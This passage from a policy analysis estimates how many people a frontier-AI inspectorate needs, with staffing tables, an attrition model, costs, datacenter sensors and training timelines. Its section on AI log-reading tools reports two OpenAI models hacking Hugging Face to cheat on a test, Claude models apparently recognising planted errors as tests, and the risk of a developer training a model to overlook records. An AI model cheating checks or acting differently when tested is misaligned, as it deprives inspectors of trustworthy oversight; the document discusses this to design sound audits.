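Supporters of private verification think it would avoid the government's hiring problems. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes private verifiers as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do it first and hand it over gradually. In a September letter, the group and more than a dozen others asked the Senate to require independent audits (Americans for Responsible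 Innovation, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

A private firm can offer a good engineer more money, and sooner, but it would recruit from the same small group, so licensing private firms would not by itself increase the number of people who can do an audit. Competition for these people has already begun. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence") has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. METR, one of the few organisations with relevant experience, has about 35 employees.

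### An illustrative estimate of 200 people

The figures below are illustrative. They assume one national inspectorate with legal access to every developer and datacenter it needs to see.

| Work | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Resident evaluators | 6 developers × 8 people | 48 |
| Datacenter visits | 100 sites × 2 visits × 4 people × 2 weeks ÷ 40 working weeks | 40 |
| Analysts, trainers, managers and other support | Assumed | 112 |
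| Total | | 200 |

Six developers is close to the Institute for Security and Technology's count of about five, but the number depends heavily on the legal definition. The European Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Placing eight resident inspectors at each of 30 companies would take 240 people.

Eight residents per company is also a guess. Anthropic has given desks to six METR employees, while American regulators once had about 110 people inside JPMorgan Chase. Eight people provide 320 person-weeks of work a year. METR's study at Anthropic took about 28, so a resident team could do eleven such studies a year if it did nothing else. That seems adequate for a company that releases a few major models a year, but not if evaluators must also test every model before internal use.

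The number of datacenters is the least certain figure in the table. Even Epoch AI's map covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and much of the rest may be in sites that nobody has listed publicly. At two visits a year, every further 100 sites would require 40 more inspectors. Visiting the 20 largest sites four times a year and the other 80 once would reduce annual visits from 200 to 160 and the visiting staff from 40 to 32.

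The two weeks per visit include preparation, travel and writing the report. NRC inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time on site when they worked from regional offices. At that rate, a two-week visit would leave two or three days inside the datacenter, where a team can check 300 serial numbers in a day.

The support figure may be too low. The table includes 1.3 support staff for each person in the field, while the IAEA's safeguards department had 2.3 for each inspector in 2018. Using the IAEA's ratio would raise the total from 200 to 294. A national body would need fewer translators and diplomats than the IAEA but more lawyers, because companies can take it to court.

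At IFP's rate of $456,000 per post including overheads, 200 people would cost about $91 million a year. The $100 million in the earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have covered this, but the $20 million in Obernolte's bill would pay for about 44 people. Neither sum was meant for datacenter inspections.

An international inspectorate might need many more people if it had to watch sites continuously. The draft treaty on superintelligence, for example, would let inspectors stand guard over chips that the owner has switched off. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,600, so keeping one guard on duty around the clock takes five or six people. Two guards at each of 100 sites would take about 1,100 people, four times as many inspectors as the IAEA has worldwide. Cameras and seals would be far cheaper, as long as somebody visited often enough to check them.

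### How fast the force could grow

A simple formula shows how the size of an inspectorate changes from year to year:

N(t+1) = (1 − q) × N(t) + c

N(t) is the number of qualified staff after t years, q is the share who leave each year, and c is the number who qualify each year. Suppose the inspectorate starts with 40 people, which is probably about the size of CAISI, and each year 20% leave (q = 0.2) and 54 more qualify (c = 54). After one year, 32 of the original 40 remain, so N(1) = 32 + 54 = 86.

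| After | If 20% leave each year | If 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 86 | 90 |
| 2 years | 123 | 135 |
| 3 years | 152 | 176 |
| 4 years | 176 | 212 |
| 5 years | 195 | |
| 6 years | 210 | |

Halving the departure rate brings the inspectorate to 200 people two years earlier. Departures have little effect at first because there are few people to lose. But by the sixth year, with a 20% departure rate, 39 of the 54 newly qualified people only replace people who have left.

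The slower route also costs more, because the inspectorate trains 324 people in six years at the higher departure rate, compared with 216 in four years at the lower one. A year's training costs about $351,000 per person at IFP's rate, so the extra 108 trainees cost $38 million. That would pay for a bonus of roughly $70,000 a year for every member of staff during the four-year build-up, so a government that doesn't raise its engineers' pay may spend the same money on replacing them.

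The number who qualify each year matters too. The force can't grow beyond c ÷ q, because at that size as many people leave as qualify. This table gives the years needed to reach 200 from a start of 40:

| Qualifying each year | 10% leave | 20% leave | 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 years | Never (limit 150) | Never (limit 100) |
| 40 | 6 years | Never (limit 200) | Never (limit 133) |
| 54 | 4 years | 6 years | Never (limit 180) |
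| 80 | 3 years | 3 years | 4 years |

With 80 people qualifying a year, the inspectorate can tolerate a lot of departures. With 40, retention decides whether it ever reaches its target.

An annual departure rate of 10% is plausible for nuclear inspectors. The IAEA's older intake of 20 to 30 recruits a year for a force of 250 implies a rate of 8% to 12%, if the force stayed the same size. AI specialists have better offers elsewhere, so 20% seems a safer assumption for them. The rate could be far higher with 24-month posts like those at the British institute. If nobody renewed, 54 recruits a year could sustain only 108 people.

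Qualifying 54 people a year would be ambitious. The British institute added roughly 40 technical staff a year during its fastest growth, with exemptions from normal hiring rules, and it did not have to train them as inspectors. UNMOVIC trained 50 to 60 people at a time, but its course lasted only a month. An AI inspectorate could probably match that pace for people who count chips and trace power cables.

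The table also assumes that the first class qualifies within a year. If qualification takes two years, as it can for NRC residents, no one joins the original 40 in the first year. The inspectorate then takes seven years to reach 200 at a 20% departure rate, or five years at 10%, not counting hiring time.

On these figures, a regulator that took five months to hire its first class and a year to train it would use 17 of the 18 months before the SAFE AI Act's powers took effect. It would then have between 80 and 90 qualified people, just about enough to fill the field posts in the estimate, but almost nobody to support them. If Congress shortened the delay, the powers might take effect before the evaluators were ready. Congress would do better to pay for hiring before the bill passes, as GAO recommended for arms inspectors.

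An inspectorate could also have 200 staff and still be short of the few people who matter most. Suppose 30 of the 200 must be engineers who understand frontier training runs, with three on each resident team and 12 in a central group. If the inspectorate starts with five such engineers and hires six a year, it will have 31 after six years if 10% leave each year. If 20% leave each year, it will have 23 by then and never quite reach 30. The 15 specially paid experts in Obernolte's bill would fill half of these positions if they were all such engineers.

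### Loans, chip counts and sensors

Staff on loan help most if they train recruits. Suppose 20 people come on loan for the first two years. If they only carry out inspections, the inspectorate will be no larger after they leave than if they had never come. If each instead trains one additional recruit a year, 74 people will qualify in each of those two years. With 20% of inspectors leaving each year, the force will reach 199 after four years, compared with 176 without the loans. Obernolte's bill would at least require the Commerce Department to report each year on gaps in CAISI's staff and whether temporary postings could fill them. It would also let CAISI exchange staff with similar institutes abroad.

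An inspectorate can also start with the work that takes the least training. Forty people are enough for all 200 datacenter visits in the estimate, and inspectors who only count chips might be ready in about six months. When the auditors qualified a year or two later, they could compare these counts with each developer's logs.

Governments can't leave the counting to manufacturers, because a seller usually knows how many chips it shipped, but an inspector has to find out where they are now. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to the company Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had not known that chips were going to China through Megaspeed.

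If remote sensors (a power meter and tamper-proof cameras) replaced one of the two yearly visits to each datacenter, the inspectorate would need 20 fewer people. Assuming 20% of staff leave each year, it would reach the new target of 180 in five years instead of six. Some of this saving would be lost because people would have to install and repair the sensors and investigate alarms.

Kimpson and colleagues' studies suggest that power meters are better at detecting training at a site declared to do none than at detecting hidden work alongside a declared training run. Inspectors could therefore reduce visits to sites declared as inference-only sooner than visits to sites that train frontier models.

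### AI tools that read logs and code

If each of 100,000 accelerators made one log entry a minute during a 90-day training run, the log would have about 13 billion entries. Ordinary software can add up the numbers and find gaps. AI models would be more useful for the rest of the evidence, such as source code, engineers' messages and notes on crashes. A model could look for messages about restarts that have no matching log entry, and give an auditor the ten strangest cases to ask about.

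If AI tools did the work of 25 of the 112 support staff, the target would fall from 200 people to 175, and the inspectorate would reach it in four years instead of six at a 20% departure rate. This small reduction saves two years because growth is so slow near the end. If the sensors were used as well, the target would be 155, and the inspectorate would have 152 people after three years.

If inspectors used a model made by the company under inspection, the company could train it to overlook certain records, or might see the inspectors' questions if the model ran on the company's servers. The model might also mislead inspectors without anyone at the company intending it. Two OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face in July to cheat on a test, so inspectors can't assume a capable model will do an assigned check honestly.

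Using a competitor's model avoids the first risk but creates another, that the competitor could see the logs. To prevent this, the government would have to run the model on its own isolated computers, with the maker's agreement. An open-weight model would be simpler because the government would not need that agreement. In the British institute's cyber tests, open-weight models were only some months behind closed ones, so they may be good enough for reading logs. CAISI already looks for backdoors in foreign models and could check an open model before inspectors used it.

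Inspectors can test any of these tools by planting errors. If a model finds 95 of 100 planted errors, it probably misses about 5% of similar real ones. Two models that each miss 10% would together miss 1% only if their mistakes were unrelated, which is unlikely because developers train their models on much the same text. A model might also get a misleadingly good score if it recognises the planted errors as a test, as Claude models sometimes seemed to do in the British institute's replays.

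People could also recheck a random sample of the files the model passed. As with serial numbers, a clean sample of 300 would suggest that errors were rare. That is reassuring for routine records, but much less so if the company wants to hide one particular file, because a sample of 300 from 100,000 files has a 0.3% chance of including it.

So inspectors can rely on these models much more for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model finds a discrepancy between two logs, an auditor can confirm it by checking both, no matter who made the model. But to confirm that there are no problems, the auditor would have to repeat much of the model's work. AI tools could therefore let each engineer examine more evidence, but the inspectorate would still need engineers to decide which parts to check by hand.

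### Whether training can keep up with AI

An engineer who joined an inspectorate in early 2027 and took two years to qualify would finish in 2029. By then, developers might have replaced their chips and changed how they train models. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before strengthens this worry. On this view, governments will always be training inspectors for the previous generation of AI.

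The objection applies to only part of the job. Interviewing, forensic accounting and law change slowly, and the physics of electricity doesn't change. Machine-learning engineering and chip hardware change quickly, so staff in those fields would have to keep learning. This would require few extra staff. If every visiting inspector spent four of their 40 working weeks on retraining, the inspectorate would need about 44 visiting inspectors instead of 40.

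Finding teachers would be harder. Resident evaluators could help, because they would see new methods as the companies introduced them and could revise the course. The July FRONTIER text would require the Under Secretary to withdraw a private verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. A government should apply the same test to its own inspectors, perhaps with a yearly exercise on records from a recent training run.

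A small early team could also train the rest. If each engineer teaches one new engineer a year, and trainees can teach after a year, a team of five experienced engineers would grow to 9 after one year, 16 after two and 29 after three, even if 20% leave annually. That is close to the estimate of 30. Starting a year earlier almost doubles the number available on any later date, so the first five are worth hiring even before a law establishes inspections.

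This reply is weakest in assuming that trainees can teach after one year. An engineer who has learned from a colleague and a practice cluster may know the procedure well but still lack experience of a real frontier run. If only half the trainees become good enough to teach, the team will grow much more slowly. The early team would need access to developers' training runs from the start, by voluntary agreement if necessary, so that trainees learn from current examples.

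Even under good assumptions, three years may be too long. If AI becomes dangerous within 18 months, the government will have at most the 80 or 90 people from the first class, and perhaps ten engineers who can audit a training run. It would then make sense to place those engineers at the two or three companies with the strongest models and leave most datacenter visits to staff who count chips.

The law also determines what happens when the staff fall behind. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI would test every frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. A shortage of evaluators would then leave the public with untested models, and developers would lose nothing. Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, the model would have to wait for approval, so developers would have a strong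 reason to want the inspectorate well staffed and a reason to press for quick approvals. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI limit how fast models improve, which could give inspectors time to catch up, but CAISI would need some of the same scarce engineers to check compliance.
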